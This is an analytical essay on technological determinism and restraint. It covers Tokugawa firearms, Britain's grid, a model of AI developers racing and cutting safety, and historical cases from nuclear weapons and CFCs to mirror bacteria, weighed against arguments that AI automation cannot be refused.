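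The first half of this story is largely wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out the case that Japanese historians have made against Perrin since the 1980s. The authorities mostly restricted who could carry swords in public, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to drive animals off their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. After a major rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of one domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor promptly gave them back.

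Warriors founded schools of marksmanship and treated shooting as a martial art, so they didn't despise guns either. By one estimate, the country had 150,000 to 200,000 guns throughout the period.

Japanese gunmaking stagnated under the shogunate, which controlled orders at the main gunmaking centre and paid the gunsmiths there whether or not they made anything. In Sakai, another centre, the number of gunsmiths fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715. By the time Perry arrived, the Japanese had done little to improve their guns. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy (2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant. This overstates what happened, since gunsmiths went on working, but the shogunate did impose controls.

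This weaker story still fits Dafoe's theory, because Japanese weapons fell behind while competition was weak. But it is no longer an example of a people giving up a technology because they disliked it. The Tokugawa did end the competition among Japan's regional lords, by limiting their access to weapons, making them travel regularly to the capital and keeping their wives and heirs there. Doing so took a military victory and a harsh system of control, and it had no effect on anyone outside Japan.

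The second half of the story is sounder, but foreign pressure alone doesn't explain it. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state while Qing China failed to. Both countries faced foreign threats in the second half of the nineteenth century, and in 1800 the Qing state had been the more centralised. Dafoe can answer that China suffered for its failure, including by losing a war to Japan in 1895. That is a good answer for a theory about which societies prosper, but no one could have predicted from the size of the threat alone which country would modernise in time.

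### Britain's electricity grid

Dafoe's other case is a domestic one, British electricity supply, which started small. *How the world's first electric grid was built*, in Works in Progress, describes how a London gallery owner installed a generator in 1883 to light his paintings without the smoke of gas lamps. Supply stayed local for decades, with separate power stations serving different areas. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that this arrangement suited British ideas of democracy because it kept power stations under local control.

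The First World War made it costly. Factories needed far more electricity, and the Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners* describes how the extra demand exposed the suppliers' lack of co-ordination. Dafoe's article treats the war as the point at which Britain could no longer afford its preference for local supply. (In the interview he names the Second World War, but Parliament had passed the law behind the national grid in 1926.)

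The timing doesn't suggest that competition simply forced Britain to build the grid. In 1919 the government appointed commissioners to encourage electricity suppliers to work together, but gave them no power to compel anyone. Western Power Distribution, an electricity network company, reports that very few suppliers set up joint schemes. Parliament created a central board to build the grid only after another official report in 1925. Britain therefore kept its inefficient system for years after the flaws had become clear during the war, and no rival punished it for the delay in any obvious way.

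Historians also disagree about the motive. Hughes and Leslie Hannah stress economic efficiency, while Coleman (2019) argues that the grid was also strategic, meant to keep electricity flowing if enemy attack, strikes, sabotage or accidents disabled one source. Only enemy attack clearly comes from military competition, and 1926 was the year of Britain's General Strike. A country with no foreign rivals could still have wanted cheaper and more reliable electricity. The case is good evidence that rising costs can wear down a political preference, but weaker evidence that competition between countries was the cause.

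### Competition with and without a common law

Dafoe thinks some kinds of competition are more powerful than others. Competition under a shared law is the least deterministic. If one mill owner refuses to employ children, competitors with lower costs may ruin him, but a parliament can forbid child labour in every mill at once, so that no owner is put at a disadvantage. Military competition between strangers is the most deterministic, because no one can make a rule for both sides and each has reason to fear the worst. Most rivalry between modern states falls in between, since they trade, sign treaties and inspect one another.

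Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely doesn't design its cities out of fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly and that the world now has more of a common culture, but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still move politicians to act. They do, but the decision then depends partly on whether the politicians believe the warning.

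He also warns that the theory can become a set of untestable stories. With enough ingenuity, someone can find a military or economic advantage in almost any practice that has survived. Vicarious selection makes this easier, because a country that adopted a weapon without facing a threat may have been anticipating one. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how intense the competition was before looking at what people adopted. They could then check whether threatened countries adopted useful technologies sooner than equally rich countries that were safe.

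### A race to build the first AI

Competition can also affect how carefully people build a technology they all intend to have. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

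The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is decisive if skills differ by at most one point but matters much less if they differ by up to eight.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. But the team would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

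se / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases, and rises as skill matters more.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the next by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then score about s − Δ, whereas staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake, which means

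s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With a gap of 0.5 it could have taken full precautions.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own skill but not the others'. The less skilled a team is, the more precautions it drops. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

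| Weight of skill, μ | Teams | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of a smaller group.

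Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's skill, not even their own. When they know everyone's skill, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions, and close races are common. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of secrecy that the model leaves out: it makes it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

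Reducing enmity helps in every case. With five teams and μ at 4, halving enmity lowers the risk from 20% to zero if no team knows any team's skill, from 33% to 4% if each knows only its own, and from 45% to 27% if everyone knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They also suggest favouring lines of research where taking risks adds little speed.

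These results depend on a few strong assumptions. In the model, only the winner builds an AI, so coming a close second is worth no more than coming last. Precautions also always slow a team down. If customers refused to buy unsafe systems, or if safety research also made the systems work better, a careful team might be ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms every team equally. If the losers could escape it, losing would be less bad and teams would have less reason to race. The paper adds a windfall clause to the model, which is a promise by firms to share extraordinary profits. If the losers get some of the money, the promise works much like a reduction in enmity.

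The rivals' goals matter even more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies, each trying to maximise its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. Both cut safety to the minimum. But safety only slows a country down in this formula, so each country would cut it even if it did not care about its opponent. The result follows from assuming that governments value power and give no weight to disaster, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model fear disaster and sometimes take full precautions.

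The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the firms are level with each other, there are equilibria in which both pause, provided their AI is not too far beyond what safety research can handle. If it is further ahead, they race. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pausing. However, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

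## When have valuable technologies been held back?

In a model, two firms in a race can both decide to pause. We have to look at history to find out whether people have ever held back a real technology they had good reason to want.

Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology that some actor had a strong incentive to pursue. A country may adopt a technology twenty years later than it could have, use it only for some purposes, or ban it while its neighbours carry on. Restraint can also be worldwide, with nobody using the technology for generations. Only this last outcome would refute Barnett and colleagues, who accept that delay and regulation are possible.

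Restraint is hard to count because successful cases leave few traces. A weapon that a committee rejected on paper may survive only as a file in an archive, while the weapons that governments failed to ban are well known. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people therefore underestimate how common restraint is. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But it is just as easy to overestimate restraint by counting cases such as a company dropping a project because it would lose money.

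AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to exclude such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

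### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what Americans lose because new reactors cost so much to build. If 20% of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal, and nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under different rules, Americans would save $16 billion a year. They would also avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and about $30 billion of climate damage.

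Safety regulation, rather than a ban, held back nuclear power in the United States. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and national organisations grew out of such campaigns, but they could not defeat nuclear power in national politics. Federal regulators, however, kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger doesn't know whether opponents of nuclear power intended the delays and higher costs or regulators simply had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors.

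Some European voters and governments openly rejected nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. Germany's government also responded to Fukushima by deciding to close its reactors, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Closing the first half of the reactors added an estimated $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

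The American saving is the weakest of these figures. It depends on American builders getting close to South Korean construction costs, about a quarter of their own, and it disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas instead of coal. Even if the figure is right, $16 billion is only 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. A country can give that up without falling behind, as Barnett and colleagues would expect of a technology with good substitutes. Most of the loss is deaths and climate damage, which power companies don't pay for.

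France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so the restraint was local, but it still had effects elsewhere. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that this is because builders who complete few plants have little chance to learn how to make them cheaper. Solar panels became cheap because manufacturers made many of them and learned how to cut costs along the way.

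Restraint of this kind can also end. By 2026, large technology companies were partnering with start-ups that develop small and advanced nuclear reactors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### Cooling the planet

Aircraft could cool the Earth by releasing fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. No country has tried this form of geoengineering, though AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

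Climate scientists did much to prevent geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, wrote an article taking it seriously, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, and governments rarely funded research on it. When researchers proposed outdoor experiments, environmental groups lobbied advisory committees and governments to stop them. Between 2010 and early 2023, researchers tried to arrange two experiments in the stratosphere, and neither took place. Large countries seem unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested, so opponents have only had to stop small experiments to prevent its use.

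The estimated benefit in trillions is spread over the whole world, and much of it lies decades ahead, so the temptation for any one country is smaller than it looks. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year. He also thinks the risks are much smaller than those of continued warming, but a government might reasonably worry about being blamed for a neighbour's drought. If so, governments held back partly out of self-interest.

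Scientists' disapproval doesn't stop everyone, either. In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons in Mexico without asking permission. They carried sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. The Mexican government soon announced that it would ban such experiments.

### Infecting volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose far fewer volunteers to the disease, and can have an answer in about two months. About 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19. Researchers ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

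AI Impacts (2023) attributes the delay mainly to ethics boards, which must approve medical research on people. The US Congress established them in 1974 after a series of scandals, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. A board that approves a fatal experiment gets the blame, but hardly anyone notices the lives lost when a board is slow to approve a useful one. Members therefore have good reason to be cautious, even when drug companies and politicians are in a hurry.

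Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have produced vaccines two months sooner. He calculates that this would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives, based on a two-month share of the pandemic's total cost. When he instead compares American deaths before and after vaccines became available, he gets only about 20,000 lives saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

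The two-month saving is doubtful. Heninger writes that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12–18 months, but could take as few as eight, because researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Eight months of preparation would have lasted until September and the trial until November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced their results. Heninger gets a saving by assuming that researchers could have finished preparing by July. He also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but calls this very speculative. In *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs HRPPs*, a critic named London adds that researchers would still have needed safety data on older people, whom nobody would deliberately infect.

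So the value forgone could be trillions of dollars or nothing. It is also unclear who was tempted by it. AI Impacts's biggest doubt about all three studies is that the benefits to society were huge, but it is hard to find anyone who could have collected them. Pfizer, for example, might have gained little from selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand wasn't changing that quickly.

### A list of 160 candidates

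Maas has gathered many more examples. In an online comment, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases and said many needed much more investigation. The cases include a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and weapons to spread radioactive dust, which the American, British and Soviet governments all abandoned.

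Other candidates don't involve restraint in the ordinary sense. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japanese records contradict the claim that Tokugawa Japan banned firearms.

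Early electric cars are the most disputed example. They sold well in America around 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to taste, as buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Critics reply that the batteries were too poor. Petrol holds hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as the lead-acid batteries of that time, so even with the energy wasted in the engine, petrol cars could go much further between stops. Lithium-ion batteries, which made electric cars competitive again, reached the market only in 1991. The critics have the better explanation. Taste may have hastened the decline, but people who wanted to drive between cities had a practical reason to buy petrol cars.

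Even if only 40 of the 160 cases hold up, they would show that restraint sometimes happens. To learn how often it works, researchers would also have to count the failures, since 40 successes in 60 attempts is a much higher rate than 40 in 4,000.

### The bomb that most countries didn't build

Nuclear weapons are a better test because many people wrote down their predictions beforehand. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to build atomic weapons had yet "resisted the temptation" to do so. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects Healey's remark and many other forecasts. The table also includes two forecasts by John F. Kennedy, from *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (Carnegie Endowment 2003) and *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard 2012).

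| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 countries with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | 5 had weapons |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, February 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade | 2 did, China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Possibly 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | 6 to 8, depending on how one counts India and South Africa |
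| Leonard Beaton, defence analyst, 1966 | 24 named countries could join by 1995 | 2 of the 24 did, Pakistan and South Africa |

Forecasters sometimes underestimated how soon a country would build a nuclear bomb. In August 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one five days later. The Soviet Union faced the strongest rival and moved faster than expected, while most other countries never built a bomb.

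Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its half-dozen bombs, leaving nine countries with nuclear weapons. About two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb in case they need one. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that almost every other invention of the 1940s, including jet engines, radar and electronic computers, has spread around the world.

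Yusuf says the early forecasters erred because they looked at which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which wanted one. Many didn't, because the United States had promised to defend them. Sweden and Switzerland gave up early because of the cost, according to former US Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

It is less clear how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contributed. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers give it the pivotal role. But the treaty at first had little power to catch cheats, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes refused to join. Only 57 countries had joined by the end of 1970, compared with 191 today, so it probably mattered more later.

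Fear that nuclear weapons would spread may have helped to prevent it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civilian nuclear power programme makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The risks of detection and sanctions exist largely because governments that expected power stations to lead to bombs set up rules to prevent it.

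A determinist can fairly answer that nobody stopped the bomb. The great powers built it, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Allies without their own bombs relied on another country's, and may stop doing so if they no longer trust its promise to protect them. Worldwide abstention failed. But Healey's version of determinism, in which every country that can build the weapon does so, was also wrong by a wide margin.

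### Biological weapons and Soviet cheating

In 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspectors.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

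Determinists can cite the Soviet germ weapons program as evidence that a government will break a ban when nobody can catch it. But they have a harder time explaining why the United States gave up germ weapons while its main rival kept developing them, and did not fall behind as a result. American leaders still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. Countries that give up a weapon therefore fall behind only if it brings a real advantage, and Soviet leaders may have been wrong to think germ weapons did.

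### Replacing CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. Every country in the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

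The protocol's members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Only a few chemical companies made CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. Cheating was also fairly easy to detect, because CFCs collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had risen since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

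The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest success of worldwide restraint, but also one of the easiest. The United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because an American government analysis found that it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Preventing skin cancers would alone be worth far more than the cost.

CFCs also had substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but many of them came after the agreement. Dugoua's patent counts showed that the agreement spurred inventors to develop them. If a ban can lead to the substitutes that make it bearable, a lack of substitutes beforehand doesn't show that the ban will fail.

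### Cloned people, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Scottish scientists produced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, but few people have much reason to want it, since most cloned animal embryos die and infertile couples have safer ways to have children.

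Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit, is more tempting. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Nobody has confirmed another such birth since then, although thousands of laboratories have the necessary tools.

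Barnett and colleagues cite slow payoff as a reason cloning was held back. It would also deter a country from editing embryos, but not a fertility clinic, because parents would pay the clinic immediately. Bans and professional disgrace seem to have helped hold back embryo editing, as does the availability of an alternative: most couples who carry a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The restraint is also recent, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

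The newest example is mirror-image bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that viruses and other natural enemies might be unable to attack them, so they could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

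Researchers estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, so nobody has yet had to refuse a finished technology. The bacteria would also bring little advantage, because chemists can already make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living cell, and a country that released the bacteria would endanger itself. If restraint fails in this relatively easy case, it is unlikely to succeed in harder ones.

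### Presses, looms and codes

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of authorities who tried to control a technology and failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s, but the software spread over the internet.

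All three examples are valid, within limits. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of Arkwright's machines, so customs officers had nothing to find when he sailed to America in 1789. Within about a year he had the machines running in Rhode Island. The American authorities investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free encryption program, for three years and then dropped the case. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its controls on encryption.

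However, no one in these cases tried to do without the technology. The monarchs used printing and wanted to control what others printed. They had some success, since Protestants never won more than a small following in Spain or Italy. British ministers wanted to keep the machines for British manufacturers, and American officials wanted encryption that they could break. These failed attempts are evidence that it isn't easy to limit who uses a technology and how, but they are weaker evidence about whether everyone could agree to abstain from using it.

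The attempts also had effects while they lasted. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with weakened encryption, which a researcher in France broke in eight days in 1995. Printing was delayed longest in the Ottoman Empire, where Muslims did not open a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had forbidden printing or readers were content with the work of scribes.

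### Does anything break the rule?

Barnett and colleagues' rule is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it brings quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. Nuclear power, CFCs, cloning, mirror bacteria and geoengineering don't contradict this rule. The first four had substitutes or little expected benefit, and the benefits of geoengineering would come slowly.

The case closest to an exception is Argentina and Brazil. They were regional rivals, both had nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb, and neither had an ally's nuclear weapons stationed on its soil. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and neither built a bomb, although a bomb would have worked quickly and no other weapon is like it. A determinist can reply that neither country seriously expected the other to attack, so a bomb would have brought little advantage. That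 is plausible, but it means the advantage depends on how the two governments regard each other, which they can change.

Missile defence may also have been held back. In the late 1960s, Yusuf reports, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might build as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers. The superpowers then agreed to limit such systems, and the Soviets ended up with about 100 launchers around Moscow. Each side gave up a defence that its main rival also wanted. But the systems of the time worked badly, and either side could have overwhelmed them cheaply with more missiles. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2002.

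So no case clearly breaks the rule, but very few have tested it. A proper test needs an overwhelming technology and a serious attempt to stop it before anyone has it. The atomic bomb was overwhelming, but governments discussed international control only after the United States had used two. Historical evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rule, which for now rests mostly on the argument about competition.

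### Comparing the cases

The table scores each case on five features that might make restraint easier. The scores are rough judgements. "Harm to the user" means probable harm to the people or country that adopts the technology.

| Case | Result | Substitutes | Payoff | Capable actors | Detection | Harm to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Local bans and delay | Good | Slow | Dozens of countries | Easy | Low |
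| Geoengineering | Nobody has deployed it | Partial | Slow | Several large countries | Easy | Uncertain |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Delay | Good | Fast | Few companies | Easy | Some, to volunteers |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Partial, for allies | Fast | About two dozen more countries | Fairly easy | High, if a rival retaliates |
| Biological weapons | Ban, with Soviet cheating | Good, for nuclear powers | Uncertain | Many countries | Hard | High |
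| CFCs | Almost complete worldwide end | Good, mostly after the ban | Fast | Few companies | Easy | High, but shared |
| Human cloning | No known case | Good | Slow | Many laboratories | Hard | High, to the child |
| Heritable gene editing | Three known children | Good, for most couples | Slow for countries, fast for clinics | Many laboratories | Hard | High, to the child |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody has made them | Good | Slow | Few laboratories | Hard | Very high |
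| Printing press | Control mostly failed | Poor | Fast | Many workshops | Hard | Low |
| Textile machinery | Export ban failed | Poor | Fast | Many manufacturers | Hard | Low |
| Encryption | Controls failed | Poor | Fast | Anyone with a computer | Hard | Low |

People have held back technologies most fully when they had substitutes and the technology endangered its own users. Easy detection also helps, as the contrast between CFCs and Soviet germ weapons, which were easier to hide, suggests. But cloning shows that people may hold back even when violations are hard to detect, if they have little to gain. Countries succeeded in restricting CFCs even though the chemicals brought quick benefits.

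The three clear failures at the bottom of the table have the same score on every feature. Barnett and colleagues attribute them to the size of the advantage, but the cause could equally be that one person could carry the design across a border in a book, a memory or a file, which nobody can do with a uranium enrichment plant. To separate the two explanations, we would need a technology that was overwhelmingly useful but easy to detect and difficult to copy. The only one in the table is the atomic bomb, which most countries don't have.

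A dozen cases are too few for much more statistical analysis. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no case. The cases are also famous, different people collected them to support different arguments, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. Mirror bacteria and edited embryos offer a fairer test, because researchers could score them now, write down what they expect by 2050 and let someone else compare those predictions with what happened.

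## Is AI a technology that competition makes impossible to refuse?

Barnett and colleagues think AI brings exactly the kind of advantage that nobody can turn down: quick, overwhelming and impossible to get any other way. Their automation company, Mechanize, has an obvious interest in engineers believing this. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. It goes like this:

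1. A machine can, in principle, do any task.
2. Machines that replace workers scale better than tools that help them.
3. Companies and countries that use such machines outcompete the rest.
4. So machines will eventually do virtually every job, and people can choose only how soon.

An employer needs the work done and doesn't mind whether the machine understands it, so it matters little to the employer that some philosophers doubt that anything without a living brain can be intelligent (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). A better objection is that people sometimes pay to have a human do something. Chess fans still watch human grandmasters, although computers beat them long ago. A machine may also do a task badly now even if it can do it in principle. In a November 2026 test summarised in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six AI models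 tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the claim about scale with room cleaning. A cleaner using a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, so cleaning a thousand rooms at once takes a thousand cleaners. A thousand robots that work alone could do it without any people.

Robots still have to be cheap enough to replace workers. Suppose a cleaner earns £16 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour with good tools, which comes to £8 a room. A robot that cleans one room an hour is worth using only if it costs less than £8 an hour. If a better tool lets the cleaner do four rooms an hour, the limit drops to £4. Better tools can therefore delay replacement. But the most helpful tool is one that works with almost no help from its user. A cleaner who supervises a hundred of these robots is still using a tool, yet she does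 the work of fifty cleaners at two rooms an hour each, and the other 49 need new jobs unless people want many more clean rooms.

How far a country falls behind by refusing AI depends on how much AI adds to growth. If two economies start at the same size, and one adopts AI and grows by 10% a year while the other refuses and grows by 2%, the first is more than twice as large after ten years and about 4.5 times as large after twenty. If AI adds only half a percentage point to growth, the gap after twenty years is about 10%, which a rich country could accept to protect something it cared about.

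The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third step. A country can use AI without automating every job. It could use AI in research, medicine and defence but still require human teachers and judges, losing only the savings from automating those two professions. This would put it at a far smaller competitive disadvantage than a country that did without AI altogether. Even Dafoe's theory of competitive selection allows for such choices.

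### Can tools compete with replacements?

Drago accepts that each technology needs earlier ones, but thinks people can choose which kinds of AI systems to build and in what order. He points out that AI came early because of decisions that did not look profitable. Google published the design behind today's language models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He thinks these choices brought AI as general as human intelligence decades closer.

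Barnett and colleagues have some evidence against an effect that large. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that the computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That short gap suggests that computing power affected the timing more than any one decision did. But enthusiasm for AI also increases spending on computing power, so the two causes are hard to separate. Drago's examples are good evidence that people changed the date, but weak evidence that they changed it by decades.

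He also thinks AI researchers have unusual power, because so few people can advance the field. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars. When he turned it down, Meta reportedly added another $500 million, and he accepted. If enough such researchers chose to build tools for workers, those tools would improve faster. But this power may not last. AI agents have begun to take over more of the research at OpenAI, and as this continues, companies will need each researcher less.

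Drago expects demand to help as well. Workers at risk of replacement will pay for tools that keep them employable, and they far outnumber the companies looking to automate. Firms that serve them could therefore learn faster and cut costs, as makers of solar panels did. He suggests AI assistants that are tailored to one person's work and act only for that person, small models that people run on their own machines, and powerful systems with a single purpose, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He wants developers to start now, while workers still have wages to spend on these tools.

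The comparison with solar panels fails in an important way, because using a tool for workers always means paying a worker too. Solar panels and coal plants both make electricity, so solar power only had to become cheaper than coal. But once a machine can do the whole job, a person is worth employing only if she adds more than her wage. In chess, a person working with a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but the human partner now adds very little. Drago himself accepts that assisted workers may not stay competitive at every task forever. They may well stay competitive for years in jobs that depend on knowing particular people and places, which would give everyone else time to prepare.

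### Close calls and frozen water

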